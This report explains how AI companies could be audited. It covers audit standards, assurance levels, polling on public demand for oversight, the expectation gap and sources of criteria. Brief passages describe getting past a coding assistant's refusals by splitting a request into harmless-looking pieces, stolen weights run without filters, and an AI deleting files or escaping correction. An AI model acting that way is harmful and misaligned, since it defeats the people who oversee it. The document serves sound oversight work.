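# Auditing AI developers and deployers for human interests: what the public expects and what an audit would involve

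## What an audit is and what there is to audit in AI

In an audit, an auditor examines a company, system or process against stated criteria, gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. Accountants audit financial statements, certification bodies audit factories, and tax authorities audit tax returns. The report usually goes to people who have a stake in the matter but cannot check it themselves, such as shareholders who cannot count the stock in a company's warehouse. The public is in much the same position with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies keep many details of how they build and test their most capable systems confidential, sometimes for good reasons, and what they do publish often takes an expert to interpret.

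The companies are developers, deployers or, often, both. A developer builds AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also counts as a developer any company that significantly extends an existing model, for instance by training it further or connecting it to tools. It uses "frontier" only for general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best. A deployer uses an AI system on or for other people, as an employer does when it ranks job applicants with software it has bought. A developer also becomes a deployer when it puts its model into a product, or when its own staff start working with a model that nobody outside the company has seen (internal deployment).

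### The parts of an audit

The international standard *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of obtaining evidence and judging how far the auditee fulfils the criteria. The auditee is the organisation, or part of one, being examined, and the auditor is the person or firm that examines it. The criteria are written requirements, which can come from a law, an industry standard, a contract or the auditee's own policies. Evidence is verifiable information relevant to the criteria, such as records and statements of fact. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to reach findings of conformity or nonconformity, then weighs the findings together to form the report's conclusion.

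For example, a developer might publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks it tracks and what it will do about them. In it, the developer promises that before any release, staff who did not build the model will test whether it can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, and that the head of safety will sign off the results. The developer is the auditee, and its promise supplies the criteria. An outside firm, the auditor, picks five of the year's twelve releases. It reads the test logs, compares the signature dates with the release dates, interviews the testers and reruns a few tests to check the results. It finds that the head of safety signed off one release three days after it went out. The firm records this as a nonconformity and reports that the developer kept its promise for four of the five releases examined.

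The firm never looked at the other seven releases. This is normal practice, since ISO expects auditors with limited time and resources to work from samples. It ties confidence in their conclusions to how well they choose the sample. A larger limitation is that the firm checked only whether the developer kept its promise. If the tests were too easy, the developer could keep its promise and still release a dangerous model. Accountants therefore ask first whether the criteria are suitable. ICAEW's *The five elements*, guidance from the body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability as the marks of suitable criteria. The imaginary promise falls short on completeness because it covers only cyberattacks and omits models that the developer uses only in-house.

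### Who audits, and how sure they are

Auditors sort audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation examines it. For example, a bank might audit a developer before buying its product. In a third-party audit, the examiner is a government agency or an independent auditing organisation, such as a certification body.

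A developer could call an internal audit independent, in the ISO sense, even if everyone involved is on its payroll. Under the older ISO definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* reproduces, auditors can show independence simply by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. ISO now asks for independence from the activity "wherever practicable", and accepts that small organisations may not manage it in full. Outside auditors aren't employed by the developer, but they still have an interest in being hired again.

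Accountants also include the intended users in the definition of an audit. ICAEW describes three separate parties: the practitioner who gives the conclusion, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users, at least one of whom must be someone other than the responsible party. An audit gives users assurance, which is justified confidence in what they cannot check for themselves. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, describes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a greater risk and does less work, but the result must still raise users' confidence by "clearly more than inconsequential" amounts.

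Reasonable and limited assurance conclusions differ in wording, and the difference is easy to miss. If all five releases in the example had been in order, a firm giving reasonable assurance would have written that, in its opinion, the developer tested its models as promised. A firm giving limited assurance would have used the negative form set out in ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, writing that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate otherwise. It would typically have run fewer tests or drawn smaller samples, but applied the same threshold for a material error. Neither firm could offer certainty, because the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to zero. If a practitioner cannot obtain even limited assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the report's users, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants requires the practitioner to disclaim a conclusion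 or, where the law allows, withdraw.

How much reassurance a limited conclusion gives depends heavily on the subject. When auditors review a listed company's half-year accounts, they can rely on questions to management and comparisons with earlier figures because they already know the client from the annual audit and double-entry bookkeeping provides its own cross-checks. ICAEW contrasts this with a company's carbon footprint, which one person may have worked out on a spreadsheet. An AI developer's test records are probably closer to the spreadsheet, since standards for testing AI are young. Brundage and colleagues also found that published accounts of outside assessments often omit the method. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far to rely on an audit.

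### What an audit is not

Bogen (2025) notes in *Assessing AI* that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that this contributes to mismatched expectations. The activities overlap, but people use them to answer different questions.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might set a model two hundred hacking exercises and count how many it solves. Some writers, including Brundage and colleagues, use the word more broadly for any measurement of a model or a company. The count is a fact about the model, and it becomes audit evidence once an auditor compares it with a requirement and asks how the evaluators arrived at it. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. He finds it strange that proposals such as *Frontier AI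 Auditing* combine the two, because they seem to need very different skills. Accountants similarly distinguish attestation engagements, in which the practitioner checks someone else's measurement, from direct engagements, in which the practitioner does the measuring. Buck may be right that one organisation need not do everything, but an auditor who never reruns a test has to trust the developer's numbers, so a complete separation looks hard to maintain.

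Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people try to make a system misbehave. According to Bogen, organisations use it for two purposes that call for different designs. Discovering harms that nobody foresaw requires a wide range of testers who are free to choose their own methods. Testing whether a particular safeguard works may be better done by specialists following a fixed protocol. Only this second use comes close to an audit, and only if someone decided beforehand what would count as failure.

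In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out whom a system could affect, and how, before using it. An auditor can later check whether the organisation did this properly and acted on the findings. Certification is a formal statement that an auditee meets a standard. It rests on an audit, but someone who sees only the certificate learns little more than that the auditee passed. In a government inspection, officials check whether a company is meeting its legal obligations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, treats a technical audit as one component of such an inspection. ISO classes both certification audits and regulatory audits as third-party audits, so the difference between an inspector and a private auditor lies mainly in their powers. An inspector can usually demand documents, whereas a private auditor with no legal right of access sees only what the contract allows.

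### Four things to audit

An auditor of AI can examine a model, a deployed system, an organisation or a research process. The model is the trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A deployed system is the model plus everything used with it, such as its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can operate. The organisation includes all of a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and the people and rules that govern them. The research process is the work that comes before a product, including which experiments a company runs, what access it gives to experimental models, and who has to approve.

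A good result at one of these levels is weak evidence about the next. Suppose evaluators ask the model from the earlier example for help breaking into a computer network, and it refuses every time. The developer then builds it into a coding assistant that can run programs. A user of the assistant never mentions a break-in and instead asks, in separate chats, for several small tools that look harmless one by one. Brundage and colleagues warn of exactly this: a model that refuses in one chat may still contribute to harm across several, or as part of software that chains many actions together. (It also works in reverse, since strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities low-risk.)

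Suppose the assistant passes as well, because its filters catch the pattern. The company may still keep a version without filters for its own engineers, or store the weights where an intruder could copy them and run the model unfiltered. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen. They call judging the whole from a part an "abstraction error", and they argue that auditors should treat the company as the most important unit. Relying on an old audit can be a similar error. If the developer loosens a filter the week after the audit, the auditor's finding no longer describes the system in use.

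An audit can correctly assess a company's security and release rules without covering its research. If the rules apply only from release, a team may spend the preceding months training a more capable successor and letting it work on the company's internal code, with nobody outside the team reviewing the risk. Brundage and colleagues include models in development in their audit of the organisation, and they want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power, partly to catch unannounced training runs. There is still a case for auditing research separately, because the auditor needs experiment plans, approval records and logs of what the experimental models did, and a company can keep good release files without any of these.

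### From housing tests to whole companies

Algorithm auditing grew out of the "audit study" rather than accountancy. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed this method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equally good résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and count the replies. The people being tested do not know it, and the researchers usually want to learn how common discrimination is rather than catch a particular landlord or employer.

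*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using this method on internet platforms. It opens with American Airlines, which had arranged its reservation system, SABRE, so that travel agents saw its own flights first. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the reason for having built the system. In 1984 regulators ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, whose code is too complicated to interpret just by reading it and whose behaviour depends on the personal data that goes in. Besides reading the code, they described four audit designs: questioning users, sending automated queries, creating fake users in software, and recruiting large numbers of real people as testers. They preferred recruiting testers,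 largely because US computer-crime law might make the automated methods illegal.

Researchers had already begun to test algorithms from outside. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney reported that a search for a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than one for a white-sounding name to bring up a Google ad suggesting an arrest record, according to *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides from Penn HCI. Later audits in this tradition examined hiring tools and online platforms. Another outside audit found that facial-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

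Such audits had two weaknesses. Outsiders could see only what a system produced, and they tended to arrive after release, when it had already affected people. To remedy this, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, designed a process in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* in which a company's own audit team examines a product during development, produces documents at every stage and can recommend abandoning the project. They borrowed from aerospace and from medical devices, whose makers must keep a file showing how they controlled each step of the design, and they described the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They used the company's own AI principles as the audit criteria, while acknowledging that critics found such principles vague. The auditors would also be employees, and Raji and colleagues presented the internal audit as a complement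 to outside scrutiny.

Audits of whole AI companies are more recent. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and that assessors looked mainly at models and seldom at how companies were run. By their definition, frontier AI auditing did not yet exist. Among the closest examples was a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of a report by the developer Anthropic assessing the risk of sabotage by its models. They count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. Buck classifies it as entirely analysis of evidence, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* as a combination of analysis and new fact-finding. In the latter report, METR does not attribute everything to a named company, and it deliberately made developers very hard to compare.

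## What the public asks for and what it expects an audit to guarantee

Hardly anyone has yet audited a whole AI company, but most Americans want something like it. It is harder to say how closely what they want resembles an audit, because pollsters often ask about regulation but seldom about audits. A person may want the government to watch AI without caring who tests it, or want tests before release without ever having thought about an auditor reading a company's records.

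### Oversight, testing, publication and audits

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle report one of the broadest survey questions on AI oversight. In March and April 2025, they asked 2,000 US adults how important it was that AI systems with human-level abilities or better "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or higher and 48% answered 10. The wording makes agreement easy because it mentions no drawbacks and calls the overseer "responsible". The same respondents also rated American leadership in AI as important, with 72% answering 6 or higher and 37% answering 10. Some of the support for monitoring may therefore reflect how people use such scales, though monitoring still drew noticeably more 10s.

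*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports answers to a more neutral question, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 adults said "too little". In June and July, 68% of 1,320 adults did, a change within sampling error. Most of the second group had also answered the first survey. Only 8% said "too much" in either survey. Even among heavy users of AI, 63% said "too little" in the second survey. But someone who said "too little" might want stricter copyright rules and no audits.

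Survey questions about testing come closer to describing an audit. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology-policy group, in which 72% of adults wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about requiring AI companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported the requirement, including 53% who supported it strongly.

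*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports lower figures from the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 likely voters in the same month. It found that 71% supported requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, and 59% supported letting government experts test models for national-security risks. When asked to choose, 65% said companies should have to submit their most advanced models for government review, and 22% preferred to leave it voluntary.

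AI audits in the United States have so far been mostly voluntary. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that President Trump announced on 29 September 2026 that AI executives had agreed to police themselves, including through third-party safety assessments. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,202 adults a few days before the announcement, found that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it.

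Publishing the results is a separate demand, since an auditor can report in confidence to a company or a regulator. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported making companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported third-party review, so it is difficult to tell whether people value one more than the other or approve of any safety measure on a list.

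The clearest evidence on public support for audits specifically comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. In its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 78% of 1,202 adults favour letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, compared with 77% in 2024. Almost as many, 74%, would make companies tell the government on request how they trained such programs, which would help an auditor but would not make the information public. The researchers had in mind programs that make decisions about people, such as those on loans, job applications or medical claims. The result therefore applies mainly to auditing deployers, and only loosely to inspecting research inside a developer.

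### Whom people would trust with the work

Americans tend to prefer independent experts to the government or AI companies for testing and regulating AI. In the Gallup survey, where people could name more than one tester, independent experts were well ahead of the government (48%) and the companies themselves (37%). Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar order for regulators. When people could pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% AI companies. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list.

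The RAND researchers got a less clear answer when they asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above". The last was the most popular. Sargent and colleagues interpreted it as having no opinion, which was probably true of many respondents. Others may have distrusted every option, as Navigator's 17% did, and the two groups can't be separated in the data. The question was also only about who should run powerful AI, and someone who wants a private firm to run it might still want a public body to audit it.

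Among respondents who chose one of the named arrangements, more than half chose a partnership, either multinational or public-private. People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. In a statistical model, each extra point on the ten-point monitoring scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about a fifth and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about a tenth.

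The public has little trust in AI companies and not much more in politicians. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of 2,140 adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. In spring 2025, the survey firm Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an average of 54% did, with the highest share in Singapore (81%) and the lowest in the United States (31%). In Great Britain, 39% did. A public body that audits AI would start with far more public trust in Singapore than in the United States or Great Britain.

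People who strongly distrust the government also want it to audit AI, perhaps because they prefer it to companies judging themselves. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, when respondents were offered a choice of who should set safety standards and judge whether companies meet them, 62% chose the government and 24% chose the companies. Polls may overstate support for independent experts, because no pollster said who the experts were and respondents could imagine someone capable and incorruptible. A real, named auditing firm that charges a fee and hopes to keep its client might get less support.

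### How firm the opinions are

Wording makes a visible difference even within one poll. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions, and some are much more leading than others. When respondents were simply asked whether they agreed that there should be a "guaranteed 'off switch'" for the most powerful systems, 86% agreed. Two similar statements about keeping control of AI got 82% and 84%. When the pollsters set out what supporters and critics say, support for testing or formal review was between 59% and 71%. The questions also differ in subject, so one can't attribute the whole drop to wording. The institute's highest figure for regulation itself, 78%, came from a question that offered "guardrails" against an alternative few people in the actual debate argue for, in which AI models would face no requirements and users would carry all responsibility for illegal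 activity.

The Maryland researchers did more to avoid leading respondents. They gave them a briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had reviewed. The questionnaire, in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes the objections that testing would raise prices and that federal officials would build their own bias into the tests. Majorities found these objections convincing (60% and 69%), but 79% still favoured testing before use. Some of that support is lukewarm, as only 70% rated the proposal as better than "just tolerable". The survey also measures what people think after about twenty minutes of instruction, which most of the public has not had.

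Support holds up even if progress is slower. The 86% in Quinnipiac's poll had been told that standards might slow development, and 80% in the Gallup survey wanted to keep safety rules even if AI then developed more slowly. Other trade-offs reduce support more. In early 2026 Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, commissioned an online survey of 2,036 people that asked first about principles and then about trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% once it meant that the US would cede control. Similarly, 90% of respondents said it was important to verify that AI products for children are safe before use. But opinion split when they had to choose between checking products before launch and releasing them faster with continued monitoring, according to Fathom's *AI Governance*,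 so the 90% may not mean that people want compulsory audits.

Fathom has a stake in these answers because it promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess AI systems under public rules. Its *New Poll* presents the findings as timely for state lawmakers considering such a scheme. The conclusion that people trust independent experts and non-profits most suits that scheme, but it is probably right, because Gallup and Navigator found much the same. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also found scientific bodies and regulators ahead of technology companies when it asked who should decide on AI development.

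Sponsors on the other side can frame a question too. In a 2026 survey by Ipsos and Google, which Stanford HAI also describes, 58% of respondents worldwide put advancing science and medicine through AI innovation ahead of protecting affected industries through regulation. The result might have been quite different if the second option had been protecting patients.

Many respondents also seem to form their opinions on the spot. Verasight reported no "not sure" answers on third-party review, and 89% were in favour. But when the same people were asked whether they trusted the government or the developer Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, at a time when the two were in open dispute over one, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Similarly, only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, but 33% were unsure whether the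 federal government or the states should take the lead. People appear to firmly want somebody to check on AI but have much vaguer ideas about who that should be. Their wish for checks has been stable, with the Annenberg and Maryland totals barely moving between waves.

Even a firm opinion about one kind of AI may not carry over to another. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is for. People are more accepting of AI where it seems to support human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties. Support for reviewing "the most powerful AI systems" is therefore only indirect evidence that the public wants hiring software reviewed.

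### The expectation gap

Even if lawmakers gave people the audits they seem to want, people might still feel cheated, because they and the auditors could have different things in mind. Accountants have had this problem for decades. In 1974, Carl Liggio named it the "expectation gap", the difference between the performance auditors expect of themselves and what users of financial statements expect of them. For example, many users believed that a clean audit report meant the company was sound and free of fraud, while auditors believed they had given an opinion on whether the accounts were fairly presented.

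Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) divides the gap into three parts. The first is unreasonable expectations, which concern duties that no auditor could carry out at a sensible cost. The second is deficient standards, where a duty would be reasonable but no law or professional rule imposes it. The third is deficient performance, where the duty exists but auditors seem to neglect it or do it badly.

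The imaginary developer that promised to test its models for cyberattack risk illustrates all three. Suppose an auditor reports that the developer kept its promise, and a month later criminals use one of its models to break into a hospital's network. If the auditor did everything well and the criminals found a method nobody had foreseen, anyone who thought the report ruled out such an attack expected too much. If the criminals used a stolen internal model that the promise didn't cover, the standards were deficient, because they didn't require the auditor to look at internal models, though it could reasonably have done so. If the auditor signed the report without reading the test logs, its performance was deficient.

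Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. Clearer reports can correct unreasonable expectations, and better criteria can repair deficient standards. If auditors perform poorly, someone needs to supervise them, as the United States decided after Enron collapsed. An AI company or its auditor will be tempted to diagnose unreasonable expectations, since that puts the blame on the public.

Porter surveyed auditors, company officers, financial professionals and members of the public in New Zealand about a list of possible duties for auditors. She attributed about half of the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do to deficient standards, only about a third to unreasonable expectations, and the rest to deficient performance. These proportions depend on which expectations count as reasonable, and that has changed. For much of the twentieth century, auditors resisted responsibility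 for detecting fraud, but international standards now require them to seek reasonable assurance that accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error.

Nobody seems to have measured the gap for AI in this way, but the polls contain hints. The public wants a "guaranteed" off switch and children's products "verified as 'safe'", which are absolute demands, and no auditor can offer certainty. Pollsters chose these words, so the results show what people will agree to rather than what they would have asked for unprompted. Still, the 86% who want a guaranteed off switch could easily be disappointed by a report saying that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest the switch would fail.

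The pollsters' comparisons with medicines also hint at what the public expects. Navigator described its possible federal agency as similar to the Food and Drug Administration, and both the Maryland researchers and the AI Policy Institute likened the testing of AI to the testing of new drugs. A drug regulator can refuse approval, whereas a company may be free to ignore an auditor's conclusion. The public appears to want a similar power to refuse AI systems, since 80% in the Verasight poll would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. This is a reasonable expectation because governments already have that power over drugs. If an AI audit led to no consequences, the rules around it would be at fault.

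Deficient standards may well account for much of the gap in AI too, because companies often don't write down what people care about most. In March 2026 the non-profit Just Capital had 2,012 adults rank AI issues against each other, so they couldn't call everything important. According to Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI*, the top three were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Just Capital then read what 110 large companies disclose about AI. Only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation, 27 mentioned human oversight, and 37 mentioned privacy. An auditor who checked most of these companies only against their own published commitments would not examine the public's top concern.

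### Whether labels raise trust, and whether they should

A company that pays for an audit usually hopes that people will trust it more. There is less evidence than one might expect on whether they do. Only about 12% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were survey experiments, in which researchers vary what people see and compare their answers, while nearly 60% were ordinary surveys. Researchers also use "trust" to mean different things, from the reliability of a program to faith in the institution behind it, so an audit label could easily increase one kind of trust without changing another.

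In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with and without a certification label. The label raised both trust and willingness to use the AI, and the effect was stronger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection but was less able to settle doubts about how well the AI worked.

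*Do Citizens Trust Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence?* (Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in which people read about government AI projects and the measures taken to make them ethical, such as legal compliance, human involvement and protection against discrimination. The information had little or no effect on trust or on support for the projects. Prior attitudes, including trust in government and concern about privacy, predicted the answers much better. These results are compatible with the previous study's, because a government's description of its own good practices is a different kind of evidence from outside certification. If outside certification explains the difference, that is mildly encouraging for third-party audits. However, both studies measured what people said about AI in a survey, not what they did with a real product.

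Neither experiment could show whether the trust was deserved. A label that makes people more trusting does so just as well when the certifier has been careless, and an older case from the internet suggests that this is a serious problem. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried TRUSTe's privacy seal against separate data on site safety. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal. Edelman argued that TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly, so the seal appealed most to sites that had trouble winning trust on their own. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases.

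Dubious AI companies would have the same reason to seek an easily earned label, and users would be no better able to tell it from a demanding one. A more useful experiment would vary the audit as well as the label. Researchers could show some people the result of a thorough audit and others that of a superficial one, both reported in the auditor's usual language, and see whether trust rises equally in both groups. If it does, the label is raising trust without helping people tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

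## Turning human interests into criteria an auditor can check

An auditor needs criteria to check a company against. Many people would say that AI should be "aligned with human interests", meaning roughly that it should do what is good for people. Nobody could audit a company against that requirement as it stands, because it doesn't specify whose interests count, what to measure or what result would pass.

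Suppose a student asks an AI assistant to write an essay, and it does. One auditor concludes that the assistant served the student's interests, because it did what the student asked. Another concludes that it harmed the student, who learned nothing. A third worries about the classmates who wrote their own essays and got lower marks. The auditors mean different things by "interests" and are counting different people, so more evidence wouldn't settle their disagreement.

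Accountants would decline such an audit. Under IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, the international standard on which the Malaysian edition is based, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. ICAEW describes reliable criteria as those that let similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results, which the three auditors could not do.

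A usable criterion specifies what the auditor will measure, what result counts as a failure and whom the requirement protects. Bogen recommends setting the threshold before the test, because evaluators who set it afterward may be tempted to accept whatever the system scored. Bogen also warns that choosing a metric too early can obscure important concerns. For example, an evaluator who starts by counting rude words may never notice that the assistant gives dangerous medical advice. It is safer to start with an open search for harms and then narrow it to specific measurements.

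### Where criteria can come from

Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for frontier AI that was universally accepted or detailed enough, so for now an auditor has to combine several sources.

Auditors can most easily start with what the developer has already promised on its website or in its safety framework. These promises are about its actual products, and the developer can hardly call its own rules unfair. Breaking a published promise can also have legal consequences, as it did for TRUSTe when it skipped the annual checks it had promised. But if auditors check only promises, the developer that promises least will most easily get a clean report. Brundage and colleagues say that leading developers' safety policies fully cover information security but only partly cover other major risks. They therefore want auditors to choose some measures themselves, as well as confirming results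 on the ones the company prefers.

Law applies even to developers that promise nothing, and voters can remove the politicians who wrote it. Accountants presume that criteria set in law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. But a law can require action without specifying how much is enough. Bogen's example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to undergo yearly audits. Bogen argues that without concrete expectations for how platforms should deal with particular risks, it will be difficult to get them to make the right changes.

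Regulators of a single industry can be more specific because they already know who could be harmed, such as loan applicants in banking. A framework from the US bank regulator OCC (2026) is meant to help examiners evaluate how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. It covers permitted uses, human control, privacy and testing, and includes an illustrative method for sorting uses by risk.

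Technical standards offer more detail about how a company should organise its work. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation developing, providing or using AI follows to manage it. iTeh's *Information technology*, a catalogue entry for the standard, lists requirements that include impact assessments of AI systems, internal audits and the correction of failures. A developer with offices in several countries can use the same text in each. India, for example, adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

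ISO/IEC 42001 is limited as a protection for human interests because it deals mainly with management. The performance evaluation it requires is of the management system. A company could, in principle, decide to tolerate one dangerous answer in every ten and still manage that limit properly, by recording the decision, reviewing it every year and investigating every breach. The company also has some say in which requirements apply. According to the website RiskProfs, an annex contains 38 controls under nine objectives, and each organisation selects the ones relevant to its risks and justifies leaving out the others. It records these choices in a Statement of Applicability, which an auditor would be wise to read first.

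The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, comes closer to describing a good system. Its list of desirable characteristics includes safety, reliability, privacy, transparency, and fairness with harmful bias under control. It divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (setting the organisation's rules and responsibilities), "map" (working out the context and the risks), "measure" (assessing those risks) and "manage" (acting on them). Because NIST designed the framework for organisations of every size and sector, it is a good checklist of topics but a poor source of pass thresholds, since no single threshold could suit both a hospital and a music app.

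Human rights start from the people affected, including those who never use the product, so they can help an auditor notice people whom other criteria omit. For example, a loan applicant has a right to equal treatment even though the developer's customer is the bank. But governments wrote human rights treaties mainly to bind themselves, rights such as privacy and free expression can conflict, and a right to privacy does not set a maximum number of leaks. Bogen lists human rights impact assessments among the broader ways of examining a system, and cautions that organisations doing open-ended assessments have great freedom to avoid topics that implicate their own products. Rights are probably most useful for listing the people and harms to consider, with thresholds taken from other sources.

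The remaining option is to ask the public. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four reasons for adjusting an AI system's output: to make it accurate and reliable, to keep it safe, to reduce bias, and to show the world as it ought to be. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. Reducing bias and promoting ideals had less, particularly in Germany, and Americans supported all four more than Germans did. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults to pick the five principles they thought most important for guiding AI research and development. Respondents favored safety, transparency and accountability.

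One good reason to involve the public is that, according to the IAASB, an assurance engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the people who will use the report helped to select the criteria. But these surveys could only help to choose topics, since almost everyone wants accuracy and nobody said what error rate they would accept. To get thresholds from the public, researchers would have to present the trade-offs. They might ask a panel whether an assistant should refuse 5% of harmless medical questions to prevent one more harmful answer in 10,000. The public may also not want to decide everything. On average, Eom and colleagues' respondents thought 57% of future debate about AI policy should focus on science and 42% on the public's values.

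### Four kinds of risk, and the ones left out

Brundage and colleagues propose that audits of frontier developers cover at least four categories of risk. Intentional misuse is when people use AI to do harm, such as cyberattacks, fraud or creating sexual images of someone without consent. Unintended system behaviour is when AI does something neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. This category also includes people losing the ability to monitor or correct a system. Information security covers theft of model weights or users' data, and tampering with AI systems. Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from how people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence, psychosis or self-harm, and they can happen even if nobody misused the system and it worked as designed.

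For each category, auditors would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and the best practice in the industry. These sources cover some categories more fully than others. Company policies, the California and New York laws on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover information security fully. Company policies and the European code only partly cover emergent social phenomena, and the two state laws do not cover them at all. An auditor asked to assess emotional dependence would therefore have to write many of the criteria, though this may be the risk that ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

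The proposal leaves out structural effects, which come from AI changing the systems and incentives around it. Brundage and colleagues mention people gradually losing skills as they hand analytical work to AI, the transformation of the economy, and a society that copes worse with power cuts because so much depends on AI. They exclude these effects because they think an audit of a company should focus on harms that can be linked directly to what the company did or failed to do. They are not against auditing structural effects, and think that requiring companies to disclose more might help people understand them. They also expect the scope of audits to change over time.

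To check their categories, they went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve a frontier system, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that caused no serious harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is decent evidence that the list covers the sudden harms people report, but little evidence that it covers structural effects, because people don't file incident reports about gradual changes such as an accountant losing the ability to check a spreadsheet.

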